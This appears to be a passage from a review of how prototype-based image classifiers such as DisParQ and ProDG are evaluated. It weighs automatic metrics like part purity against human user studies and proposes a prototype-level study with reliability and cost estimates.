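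The comparison between the three methods is doubtful. The standard deviations are 0.44 for ProDG and 0.50 for EPIC, as expected when each answer is scored right or wrong. InfoDisent's is 0.15, which looks more like the spread of participants' averages. The figures may therefore come from separate studies with different questions. ProDG's own study used only three ImageNet photographs.

### The case for and against replacing human tests

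Huang and colleagues criticise *HIVE* because human tests take a lot of labour and give subjective results that others may not be able to reproduce. They propose their consistency and stability scores as an objective alternative.

A user study can be inexpensive when the participants don't need special expertise. Michalski and colleagues paid £12.84 an hour, and their participants took between six and ten minutes on average. That comes to about £92 for all 54 people, plus the platform's fees. The computing for live splits was probably more trouble, since the study needed machines with eight graphics cards.

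Elhadri and colleagues cite the view that the best test of an explanation is to have domain experts use it for a real task, and note that researchers rarely do so because of the cost and effort. Metrics are therefore most tempting in medicine, where mistakes also do the most harm.

The complaint that human evaluation is subjective applies to some tasks more than others. Whether ten patches look coherent is a matter of opinion, and opinions about cats and dogs differed widely in the YoursProtoP study. Finding a region has a correct answer, so a researcher can score it as objectively as checking whether a keypoint falls inside a box. Results will still vary between groups of participants, just as metric scores change when a network is retrained.

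Metrics based on part labels also depend on the judgement of whoever chose the parts. PartImageNet labels an animal's head as one part. In close-ups of a head, DisParQ divides it into snout, eyes, ears and fur, and scores lower than methods that cover the whole head with one concept. Pardyl and colleagues attribute this to the coarse labels. They may well be right, but the metric can't show whether people prefer the finer division.

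In another experiment from the same paper, Pardyl and colleagues increased DisParQ's dictionary from 1,024 concepts to 8,192. Foreground purity rose from 81.5 to 85.5 percent, but concept consistency fell from 16.3 to 5.8, so the better dictionary size depends on which metric is used. This makes the need for human evidence clearer, but the user study can't settle the choice because participants saw only one version of DisParQ.

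The same question arose earlier for heatmaps. In 2021 Nguyen and colleagues found that automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people classified images with the heatmaps' help. Heatmaps differ from prototypes, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a sensible-looking metric will track human performance.

Elhadri and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in R3, a framework that trains a model to predict people's preferences about prototypes, then uses the predictions to select and retrain prototypes. A learned score is as easy to reuse as purity, and could reflect colours and textures that part labels omit. But the model would also learn people's mistakes, and could give a low score to a background prototype that the network relies on.

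For now, metrics are most useful for finding obvious faults and for comparing versions of one network during development. A claim that people will understand the explanations has to be tested with people.

### A study that would settle the question

The DisParQ, YoursProtoP and ProDG studies report averages for whole methods or datasets. To test whether a metric can replace people, a researcher would need to compare its score for each prototype with how people did on that prototype.

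CUB would be a good place to start because it has keypoints and many networks have already been trained on it. The researcher could take 100 prototypes from each of three networks, choosing prototypes that cover the full range of purity. Choosing only the most important ones, as in the DisParQ study, would leave out many bad prototypes and could make a useful metric look useless. Twenty people would rate each prototype for coherence, and another twenty would look for it in new photographs. The regions would need to be drawn by the same method for every network, and the alternatives would need not to overlap.

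People's answers are noisy, which limits how well any metric can do. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between prototypes, then the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and even a perfect metric could correlate with that average only up to the square root of this number. With r = 0.3, the limit is 0.83 for five people and 0.95 for twenty. A metric that correlated at 0.75 with the ratings of five people would therefore be close to the best possible result.

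Participants in the DisParQ study needed about 12 seconds per question. At that speed, collecting 20 answers to each of two questions for 300 prototypes would take about 41 hours of participants' time and cost about £530 at the rate Michalski and colleagues paid. With 300 prototypes, a measured correlation of 0.50 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.58, which is precise enough to be useful. Wittenmayer and colleagues have already collected five ratings for each of about 1,000 CFM concepts, so a first version for coherence might need no new participants.

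The analysis should look within each network as well as across all three. Suppose one network has higher purity than the others and also sharper pictures, which people rate more highly. Purity would then correlate with people's ratings across all three networks, even if it had no relation to them within any one network. Purity might still help someone choose between these networks, but it would be useless for deciding which prototypes to remove.

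A moderate correlation between purity and people's understanding could also hide an uneven relationship. People might understand nearly all prototypes with high purity, but also many with low purity because those represent a colour or a texture. A researcher could then accept prototypes with high purity without showing them to people, but would have to show people the rest.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that training a network for higher purity makes its prototypes clearer. To test that, the researcher could compare three versions of each mixed prototype, one split by the YoursProtoP algorithm, one split at random and one left unchanged. People who had not sorted the patches would rate the versions without knowing which was which. If they preferred the algorithm's splits, and preferred them most where purity had risen most, purity would be a reasonable target for training.

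Testing whether explanations help people judge predictions needs a separate experiment, because an explanation usually contains several prototypes. Participants would see the same predictions, half of them wrong, and say which were right. One group would see only the predictions, a second would also see the real explanations, and a third would see explanations with prototypes from other images. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the real explanations helped, and the third group would show whether any plausible set of pictures had the same effect. The researcher could then check which metrics predict whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes.
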